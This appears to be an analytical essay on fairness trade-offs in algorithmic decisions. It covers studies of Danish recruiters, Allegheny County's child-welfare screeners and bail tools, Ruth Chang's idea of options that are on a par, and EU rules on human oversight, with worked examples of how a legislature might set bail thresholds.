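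Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in fairness, so human decision-makers don't always vary as much as judges do. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been consistent because they used the same search engine.

The results differed widely between occupations, which the averages don't show. Recruiters contacted men disproportionately in 85% of job categories, including childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women. Women had the advantage among candidates for executive management and boards, a mostly male category. Someone who wanted parity within each occupation would judge the recruiters differently from someone who wanted it overall.

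Jobindex also doesn't know whom the companies hired, let alone who would have done the job well, so nobody can calculate the recruiters' false positive or false negative rates. Nor can the study show whether greater balance led to worse matches. Vacancies with a more balanced list of contacts got slightly more positive replies from candidates, which is reassuring but is the only hint available.

### Screening calls about children

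In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a program that scores each case to help them decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of these decisions. If the county had followed the program alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the program couldn't take into account.

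The loss of accuracy is harder to establish, and Cheng and colleagues' results on it were less clear. Selective labels are again part of the problem. The program predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home, but an investigation can lead to a removal. If workers dismiss a call and no removal follows, they may have been right, or harm may have gone unnoticed.

For a time, a software fault caused the county's system to display some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in a 2020 paper that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they had a way to notice that a score didn't fit. This shows that people can catch a malfunction, but not that they can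 outperform the program when it works.

When a worker corrects a wrong score using a fact the program lacked, almost anyone would call it an improvement. Narrowing the gap in investigations may be different. If the true rates of danger differ between two groups, for whatever reason, investigating both equally often will make their error rates or predictive values differ. The workers may have been right to accept that, particularly if past surveillance of black families had inflated the scores, but they would have chosen a different balance between the criteria without satisfying them all. None of these studies of judges, recruiters or call screeners found people who had matched predictive value and both error rates across groups with different base rates.

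## Reasons for human deciders that do not depend on the theorems

Several arguments for a human role do not depend on the impossibility theorems. For example, a defendant might want a judge to hear him, and a patient might want a doctor to decide whether her treatment stops, even where a program would make fewer mistakes. These arguments support different jobs for humans, and some of them conflict.

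### Options that are on a par

Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no best answer and yet aren't ties. The simplest example in Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you. You try both and find that neither tastes better. If they were equally good, adding a dollop of whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But you may find that the pie with cream is better than plain pie and still no better than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet aren't equally good. Chang says that such options are "on a par", and thinks careers often are too. Law may offer financial security and philosophy intellectual excitement, and a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't make law the better choice.

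Parity differs from uncertainty, because you have tasted both desserts and nobody knows better than you which you prefer. It also differs from lacking a common unit, since people can rank things without one. A lifetime's achievement does more for your well-being than a slice of pie, though no scale measures both. And it differs from incomparability, because a thimbleful of sorbet would clearly be worse than a large slice of pie. Chang classifies how two options compare by whether the difference in their value favors one of them and whether it has any size.

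| How the options relate | Does the difference favor one? | Size of the difference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | More than zero | Choose it |
| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | No | More than zero | Commit or drift |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | None | Select arbitrarily, without the guidance of reason |

To commit to an option is to put yourself behind some feature of it, such as the excitement of philosophy, and so give yourself a new reason to choose it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies this idea to machines. Nothing about the options forbids a machine to toss a coin when it is uncertain or the options are incomparable, but when they are on a par, the options alone never make a coin toss permissible. The machine should instead "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang (2025) quotes Chang in *AI Agents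 and Hard Choices*. According to Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepted in a 2025 talk that a machine might predict how someone would commit, but argued that the machine's values will diverge from the person's unless she actually commits.

This argument supports involving people, but it doesn't show that a human should decide each case. On Chang's account, people can rationally drift, meaning they choose an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please their parents. A tired judge who accepts whatever recommendation is on her screen has drifted, and the defendant gains nothing from having a human decide.

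Commitment also suits private life better than public office. Someone who commits to philosophy creates a reason for herself and lives with the result, whereas a judge's commitment affects the defendant. Chang says that commitments, unlike promises, need no recognition from anyone else and can be undone a moment later. A court working this way could treat two similar defendants differently on the same morning. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) notes that Chang developed the idea for a single agent. For systems that affect many people, the paper redefines commitment as a pledge that developers make to those people about how the system will operate. Such a pledge is much closer to a promise, and making it is a rule-setter's job.

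The hard choice is often which rule to use. Wang describes research on how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients more equal access but damages some organs in transit. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and discarded any that another rule beat on some goals and matched on the rest. Each remaining rule ranks patients automatically when a liver arrives, but it cannot determine which rule to use. The researchers left that choice to policymakers.

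In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about fairness. Goodman thinks some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one, which engineers can then build into a system. The fairness theorem plays only a small part in this argument, by showing that a court can't satisfy every criterion. It doesn't show that the criteria are on a par, because one might matter more than the others. Options can also be on a par when no theorem applies, as with a choice between desserts.

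### Finding the hard cases

Some individual cases would remain, such as two job candidates with very different strengths. A program that adds up weighted scores can't recognise that these cases are hard, since it always finds a winner or an exact tie. Wang suggests giving it several defensible sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when they give different results.

Suppose the university officer awarding a bursary thinks merit should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, and need for the rest. One applicant scores 80 for merit and 50 for need, and another scores 50 and 80. With merit at 40%, the second applicant wins by 68 to 62. With merit at 60%, the first wins by the same margin. Two extra points for merit wouldn't change either result, so the choice passes Chang's whipped-cream test. A third applicant with 60 for merit and 40 for need loses to both under either weighting,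 so the program can reject her without human input. The method resembles Eckersley's incomplete rankings. Wang hasn't built it, and somebody must still decide which weights are defensible.

Chang is trying to build something similar. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project's recruitment system would flag a hard choice for the hiring committee, whose members would say which values matter most. Their answer would affect later decisions too, so in deciding one case the committee would also set a rule. The project was planned to last a year and use simplified models.

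Wang objects that handing every hard choice to a person can defeat the purpose of automation. A self-driving car might face many such choices on one trip, and asking the driver each time would be dangerous. Wang also thinks a coin toss is fine for minor hard choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. But Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine rethink its own goals as people do, and Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that Chang's commitments can't break ties for robots. If so, a machine can select an option but can't resolve the choice in Chang's sense. How much that matters depends on whether the person deciding instead would commit to an option or drift into one.

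In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that a widely used system repeats the distortion each time it ranks such options. This is a good reason not to hide a contested ranking inside a product. Publishing the ranking and letting a legislature revise it would partly address this concern.

### Answering for the loss

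Any choice between fairness criteria leaves some people worse off than another choice would have. They can reasonably expect somebody to answer for that choice. The theorem strengthens their case slightly, because it rules out the excuse that better software would have spared everyone. But they could expect the same if a tight budget had caused the loss.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes the stronger claim that someone facing a life sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment is owed a person who appreciates the stakes, makes the decision and communicates it. Susienka argues that deciding without such a person denies the affected person a basic form of respect, even if the machine's answer is correct. In Susienka's view, the people who hand over the decision also lose something, because they stop exercising their responsibility for one another. Susienka concludes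 that people are entitled to have a human decide some of these cases, and wants public debate to settle which. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* would assign decisions to humans based on the structure of the choice and the values involved, instead of the stakes.

Susienka's argument directly supports a case decider, without relying on a theorem. But if a judge is less accurate than a program, some people will be jailed who would otherwise have stayed free, and it may not comfort them that the judge appreciated the stakes. The argument also assumes that the judge has time to appreciate the stakes, and New York's bail hearings usually lasted a few minutes. It is more convincing where the person and the program are about equally accurate, or where the person who decides will go on caring for the patient.

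Responsibility can also go to the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined accidents involving automated systems and found that blame could fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A human who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Slate (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom US regulations and courts hold responsible even when automation does much of the flying.

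One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the designers and the airline had left them to take over at the worst moment.

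A reviewer in a court or a benefits office can be in much the same position. If she has two minutes per case and can't see how the program reached its score, the public can blame her for signing off on an error she had little chance to prevent. Accountability is therefore a reason to have a reviewer only if she has the time, information and authority to change the result. It is a stronger reason to have a named rule-setter, because that person chose the threshold and could have chosen another.

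Some lawyers prefer human deciders because people can explain themselves. Cox (2026) is sceptical of such arguments, but equally sceptical of the argument that machines should decide because they decide better. Evidence that judges' stated reasons often fail to match their decisions supports Cox's doubts about the lawyers' argument. But a person can at least be questioned, and an appeal can expose a false explanation given under questioning.

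### Judging people singly

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgment as a way to achieve individual justice, which he defines as deciding each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A program trained on past defendants can't do this, because it treats each defendant as it would treat anyone with the same recorded facts. Recording more facts narrows the group of similar people, but the program still generalises from that group.

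The standard reply comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual judgments are generalisations too. Suppose a judge releases a man because his sister has offered him a room. The offer is a reason to expect him back in court only because people with somewhere to stay tend to turn up. This extra fact may be valuable, but the judge uses it much as a program would.

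Schauer's reply works well for predictions and less well for other questions. Suppose a rule stops a man's benefits because he missed an appointment while unconscious in hospital. We can see that the rule wasn't meant for his case without statistics about unconscious claimants. A person with the power to make exceptions can restore his benefits even if whoever wrote the rule never thought of such a case. A program might also recognise the exception, but someone would have to authorise it to depart from the rule.

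Individual justice therefore supports having a human decide each case where the question is about desert or the purpose of a rule, and having a human hear appeals where most cases are routine. This argument doesn't depend on the fairness theorem, which is about rates across groups, but the theorem still applies to a judge's decisions however she reaches them. Careful hearings are also expensive, and if a program selects who gets one, the people it doesn't select are still judged by generalisation.

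### Fair procedures for contested values

Even a wise decision can lack authority if the wrong person made it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process. People in a free society disagree about values, and a system's behavior has to be justifiable to everyone it affects, including those who never use it. Following the user's intentions therefore isn't enough. The user of a bail tool, for example, is the court, but the person it affects is the defendant. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a matter of governance, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs.

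In a fair process for bail, a legislature might hear from defendants and victims, debate which errors to equalise, and vote in public. The fairness theorem helps here because it rules out a tool that satisfies every side, which makes it harder to present the choice as purely technical. But even if every group had the same base rate, people would still disagree about how many needless detentions to accept for each crime prevented.

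This proposal is open to Großmann's objection that people also disagree about which processes are fair. A majority could also vote through a rule whose burdens fall mainly on a minority. Democracies already function despite disagreement about fair processes, and courts that enforce rights can limit the burdens that a majority imposes on a minority.

Legitimacy is the best argument for public rule-setters, but it gives much less support to a case decider who chooses her own trade-off. If the legislature has voted to equalise false positive rates and each judge substitutes her own standard, the public no longer controls the policy. A judge who applies the legislature's standard to unusual facts is easier to defend.

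### Hiding or showing the trade-off

An open vote forces people to state what they are willing to sacrifice, which may have drawbacks. Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt's *Tragic Choices* (1978) examined how societies allocate scarce lifesaving resources. Any method conflicts with some value the society holds, such as the belief that every life is beyond price. Calabresi and Bobbitt noticed that societies often use methods that obscure the conflict. A jury can obscure it because it can reach a verdict without giving reasons, so no official has to declare that one person mattered less than another.

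A famous example is kidney dialysis in Seattle in the early 1960s, when patients far outnumbered machines. A small committee, mostly laypeople, chose who would be treated. *Life* magazine reported in 1962 that the committee had considered such things as income and churchgoing, and many people were appalled. A decade later Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought that societies tend to move from one method to another as the faults of each become visible.

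Philip Tetlock's experiments help explain why officials would rather not be seen making such choices. In a study published in 2000, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy, but they thought better of him for taking his time when he had to choose which of two boys to save. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money, and the second a tragic one.

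Participants in the same research considered insurance premiums based on the risk of fire in different neighborhoods. Many, especially liberals, turned against using the statistics once they learned that the riskier neighborhoods were mostly black. The fairness theorem assumes unequal base rates, so an official who explained it in public might meet the same reaction.

This argument supports having a human case decider who keeps quiet about the choice. The theorem's only role in it is to show that there is something to hide. The argument also conflicts with the one from responsibility, since people can't answer for a choice they don't admit to making.

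Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue the opposite in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). When a manager rejects an applicant, a court has to guess at her motives, and she may not know them herself. Someone who builds a hiring program has to specify which outcome it predicts and which data it learns from. An investigator can then change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and see whether the answer changes. The designers' choices also show how much of one goal, such as productivity, they gave up for another, such as diversity. This requires laws that make companies keep records and open them to inspection, which COMPAS's owner resisted.

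The case for showing the trade-off seems stronger, at least for courts. Tetlock's experiments show why officials are tempted to hide it, but not that hiding it serves the people who lose. Those people can't challenge a policy they can't see. Bail also trades liberty against safety, so it is closer to choosing which of two boys to save than to weighing a boy's life against a budget. Tetlock later argued that people become more accepting of a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a tragic one, which would be an accurate description of bail.

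### The same mistake everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer may not be a serious wrong. If a manager rejects an applicant because he dislikes the font on her CV, she can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same program and it has picked up the same pointless rule, she can't get a job anywhere.

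Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program, the chance is one in five. Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the difference.

Human recruiters' decisions are only partly independent of one another, because recruiters share prejudices and look for the same qualifications. In a segregated labor market, Black applicants faced the same barrier at firm after firm without any software. Ten different programs might make more varied decisions than ten managers who went to the same business school, and a single program could accept some borderline applicants by lottery.

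This argument supports variety among deciders, and humans are one possible source of it. It doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem. It also works only for people who get several chances. A job applicant can benefit from employers who disagree, but a defendant has one bail hearing, so an appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same score would be more useful to him.

### What people say they want

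If a human role depends partly on legitimacy, public opinion matters, though it can't show who decides best. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany for *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 offenders who were not at risk of reoffending, then to say how many the COMPAS program would wrongly label as at risk and how many such mistakes would be acceptable. Other questions covered credit scores, job applications and healthy living.

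On average, respondents expected error rates of about 20–30% but would accept only 5–7%. A majority (about 61%) thought COMPAS was more accurate than it is, and 25% thought it was less accurate. For Germany's main credit score, 46% overestimated the accuracy and 33% underestimated it.

These answers don't show a preference for human deciders. After the credit questions, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to answer about either programs or human experts, and found no consistent difference in the errors they expected or would accept. Respondents over 29 accepted about one or two more mistakes per hundred from human experts than from programs, while younger respondents were more lenient towards programs.

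If deciders were as accurate as people want, the fairness conflict would nearly disappear. If 50% of one group and 40% of another will reoffend, a decider with false positive and false negative rates of 5% in both groups would have positive predictive values of 95% and 93%. With error rates of 40%, as in the earlier example, those values are 60% and 50%. But no judge or tool in the bail studies had error rates anywhere near 5%, and the survey had no question about what a court should do when nobody can meet the standard.

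People were more resistant to machines in other studies. Rebitschek and colleagues cite a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of Americans thought programs for scoring parole candidates and screening CVs would be effective, yet more than half found them unacceptable. In nine studies published the same year, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked letting machines make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcomes were good. Participants objected less when the machine only advised a person. This favors having a person decide each case with a machine's advice, though people may like that arrangement because they assume the person improves the result.

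How fair people think a program is also depends on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people rated a program's decisions as fair as a manager's for work schedules but less fair for hiring. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, note that people don't always judge humans and AI systems by the same standard, so asking how a person ought to act may not reveal what the public expects of a machine. The evidence comes from a narrow set of countries. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations, and 23 of the studies took place in the United States.

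Surveys are no easier to use for choosing a fairness criterion. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate cancer-detection programs for patients of two races. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they did not know how accurate a separate program for each race would be, or knew that the two would be equally accurate. When they learned that separate programs would be, say, 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other, they tended to rate a combined program that kept this gap as fairer, even though one alternative would have raised accuracy for the second race to 88% without lowering it for the first.

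Tong and colleagues recruited through an engineering department, student dormitories and data-science groups, so other people might answer differently. But the participants changed their view of what was fair after learning one extra fact. A legislature that consulted the public about bail would have to decide whether to tell people about the base rates first, and that decision might change the mandate it received.

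## Oversight in law and in system design

The European Union has two main laws on human involvement in automated decisions. Both aim to protect people's rights, and neither relies on an impossibility theorem. They mostly provide for a reviewer and give little guidance on which trade-off the reviewer should enforce.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that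 uses an exception must safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, which is the only purpose Article 22 states. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A bank relying on either of these can therefore let a program refuse a loan if someone will review the case on request.

A person's signature alone doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, cite official guidance that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They read the EU Court of Justice's judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, as requiring human involvement that can influence the outcome. In an earlier case about screening airline passengers, the court told governments to give "clear and precise rules" to the officers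 who review a program's matches.

The article's wording may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package to simplify digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among national governments appeared to drop the amendment. The governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but that position is not yet law.

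Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. It aims to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

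The article doesn't require a person to make every decision. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

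### What a reviewer can do for fairness

Corrêa and colleagues identify three claims in the literature about how human oversight makes AI fairer: people can correct a system's bias, courts can hold people but not machines liable, and people can respond with empathy. For example, a teacher might extend a deadline after learning that a failing student has been caring for siblings.

They argue that the Act only partly supports these aims. The company that builds a system chooses most of the oversight measures, though it may know little about where customers will use the system. The Act also gives little guidance on how the customer's organisation should arrange oversight, doesn't address the risk that explanations will make reviewers too trusting, and doesn't guarantee reviewers enough time.

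The fairness theorem matters mainly for the claim about bias. A reviewer may notice that a hiring program penalises applicants for belonging to a women's sports club, and disregard the penalty. But if the bias is a gap in false positive rates that comes from unequal base rates, closing it will open a gap in another measure of fairness. The Act doesn't specify which gap the reviewer should prefer. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act mentions fairness only five times and never defines it in the binding text.

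In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a sceptical paper on human oversight. It gives the example of Poland's job centers, which from 2014 to 2019 used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. The paper also cites an experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants less accurately when a program gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

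The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that suit the job. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, failed the last condition because managers pushed staff to process notices quickly. The conditions are necessary, but when fairness criteria conflict, a reviewer who met all four would still have to decide which criterion to give up.

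### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on risk-assessment tools, and finds three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human role is enough to avoid the restriction |
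| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines the term, and the suggested ingredients either don't help much or are hard to achieve |

Green concludes that most evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. For example, London police judged three times as many of a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Later studies are more mixed. A minority of bail judges beat the algorithm they overrode, and Danish recruiters made a program's list of candidates more balanced. These results suggest that some people can oversee algorithms, but an agency can't assume that its own staff will be among them.

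Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and then blame the staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies that supplied the system had far more control over its use than the investigators did.

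Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide alone where little discretion is needed. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide without it. In the other cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

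If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would also have to plan how to monitor the system in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Green found no existing policy that required testing people and algorithms together before use.

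*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests under the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive trials. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has an override button, but only a trial can test whether she uses it in the right cases.

Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, although people may already be doing the job badly. New York's bail judges released many high-risk defendants and jailed many safer ones, and a long approval process would have let those mistakes continue. Green does say rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping the status quo. A fairer test would compare the existing process, the algorithm alone and the two together on the same measures.

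The need for discretion also depends partly on the rules. A bail judge needs a lot of discretion if nobody has told her how to weigh needless detention against crime, but she needs it mainly for unusual facts if the legislature has settled that question.

### Two arguments in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges could use such scores if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

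Green sees a contradiction in this. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it can't change any, there is no reason to use it. The court might reply that a score can tip a close case without being the main reason for the sentence. But judges would then need to know how much weight to give it, and Green cites evidence that people often don't notice how much a machine's advice has influenced them.

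The list of concerns doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a judge learns from it that COMPAS wrongly flags black defendants more often than white ones, so she discounts black defendants' scores. If the scores are calibrated, she now holds white defendants with the same risk to a stricter standard. Another judge might read the same list and discount nothing. The court ruled in July 2016, about two months before Kleinberg and colleagues released their proof, but its remedy left each judge to make the choice that the theorem shows is unavoidable.

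The brief about Philadelphia's bail system did use the theorem. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* reports that Rashida Richardson and colleagues called measures of racial fairness "currently irreconcilable" in the brief. They argued for dropping risk-assessment tools rather than adding a human reviewer. That makes more sense than the reasoning in *Loomis*, because the theorem applies to a process that includes the reviewer's decisions.

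But the word "currently" understates the problem, since no future method will reconcile the measures while base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The conflict will also remain without the tool if judges keep detaining people because they seem dangerous. To avoid it, Philadelphia would have to stop basing detention on any prediction. The brief's other objections to the tools, such as discrimination in the data, may still be good.

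### Publishing the criterion

A public body can choose the trade-off in advance and publish it. To choose well, it needs to know what each option would mean in practice. In the earlier example, a calibrated tool scores everyone's risk of reoffending as either 70% or 20%. In Group A, 600 people score 70% and 400 score 20%. In Group B, 400 score 70% and 600 score 20%.

If the court jails all the high scorers and nobody else, the false positive rate is higher in Group A. The legislature could equalise the rates by having the court release 267 of Group A's high scorers or jail 120 of Group B's low scorers, chosen at random in either case. Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for Group A and the second for Group B.

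| | Jail all high scorers | Release 267 from Group A | Jail 120 more from Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 36%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 36%, 36% |
| False negative rate | 16%, 30% | 53%, 30% | 16%, 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 58% |
| People jailed needlessly | 300 | 220 | 396 |
| Future offenders released | 200 | 387 | 176 |

Releasing people from Group A spares 80 people needless jail time but also frees 187 who will reoffend. Jailing more people from Group B stops 24 future offenders but also needlessly detains 96 people. Both policies equalize false positive rates, so a legislature that published only that criterion would leave the more important choice, between the two policies, to someone else.

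One drawback of this design is that either change would treat people with the same score differently because of their group. Raghavan cites work by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel on the legal and moral pressure against using traits such as race directly in decisions. A published rule can also become outdated, and a legislature may take years to revise it.

### Keeping prediction apart from values

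Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues, as Raghavan summarises them, would make the prediction as accurate as possible and let the decision-maker's views about equity determine how to use it. Statisticians would then be responsible for the prediction, and a public body for the policy.

For bail, the policy could be a single number. Suppose a legislature considers a needless detention w times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. If a defendant has risk p, jailing him does an expected harm of w(1 − p), and releasing him does an expected harm of p. Jailing is therefore the less harmful choice when:

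p > w / (1 + w)

The cutoff is 50% if w is 1, 67% if w is 2, and 75% if w is 3. The court in the example jails everyone who scores 70% at the first two cutoffs and releases everybody at the third. The legislature can change w without retraining the tool, and a defendant's lawyer can check whether the court applied it. This version gives errors the same weight in both groups, so it leaves the false positive rates unequal. A legislature that objected could set a different w for each group, but it would have to do so openly.

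The main drawback is that prediction and values are hard to separate completely. Somebody has to choose whether the tool predicts any arrest or only arrests for violence, which is partly a moral decision. The records may also be biased. Raghavan describes a result by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl showing that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate, under certain assumptions about how the data are biased. In that situation, it would be a mistake to fit the data as closely as possible and leave fairness until later.

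### Passing on the cases a rule leaves open

Legislators may agree on a range for w but not on an exact figure. If they all think it lies between 1.5 and 2.5, they can accept any cutoff from 60% to 71%. The court could release defendants below 60%, jail those above 71% and have a judge decide the rest. The judge would have real discretion in these cases because the published rule doesn't settle them.

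But this could require many hearings. In the example, all 1,000 people who score 70% fall within the range, so half of all defendants would need a hearing. Six hundred of them would come from Group A, so its members would bear more of any delay. Judges might also choose different values of w, which would bring back the inconsistency the rule was meant to prevent. A court could reduce that inconsistency by publishing the judges' reasons and asking the legislature to narrow the range as cases accumulate.

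Disagreement over w also doesn't show whether a case is unusual. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over cases they can't handle, since many have no way to do so. Designers would need to add a separate check, such as one that sends a benefits claim to a caseworker when official income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The caseworker also needs time to think. A claim can wait in a queue, whereas a driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only seconds.

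### Overriding only clear errors

An agency could tell reviewers to follow the tool unless it has made an obvious mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name. This fits the theorem that a fixed rule for combining two opinions is safe only if it always follows the same party, except when the other is certain. It also preserves the published trade-off, because reviewers would change few decisions.

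Such reviewers would agree with the tool nearly all the time, which could cause legal trouble. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were careless or the tool was usually right.

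A better test is how often reviewers catch known errors. Airport security staff are already tested this way. Their X-ray machines sometimes add images of fake weapons to the scans of passengers' bags and then show whether the staff spotted them. If a court's tool made one obvious mistake in every 200 cases, a reviewer who checked 40 cases a day would see about one a week and might stop looking. Adding one fake case with a known error to every 50 cases would give her about four more a week and let the court measure how many she catches. The court would have to pay for the time spent on fake cases and make sure none of them affected a real person.

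Reviewers could also record their own view before seeing the tool's. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people used algorithms, but reviewers then have to work through every case from the beginning, which removes much of the saving from automation.

Even attentive reviewers will miss a bias that doesn't look like an error in any single case. In the Commission's hiring experiment, reviewers ended up sharing the program's bias toward men. An agency has to look for such patterns across many decisions.

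### Auditing the joint record

The agency should therefore measure the final decisions as well as the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool in the example recommends jailing everyone who scores 70%, and reviewers release 10% of those people in Group A and 20% in Group B, but are no better than chance at picking the safe ones. An audit of the tool alone would still find false positive rates of 36% and 20%. But the rates for the final decisions are 32% and 16%, so the ratio of Group A's rate to Group B's has risen from 1.8 to about 2.

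For each case, the record should include the recommendation, the final decision, who made it and the reason for any override. Auditors can then compare overrides between groups, as Green recommends. They would also need data on race or other sensitive traits, which many agencies prefer not to collect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the 2026 amendment to the AI Act made it easier to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

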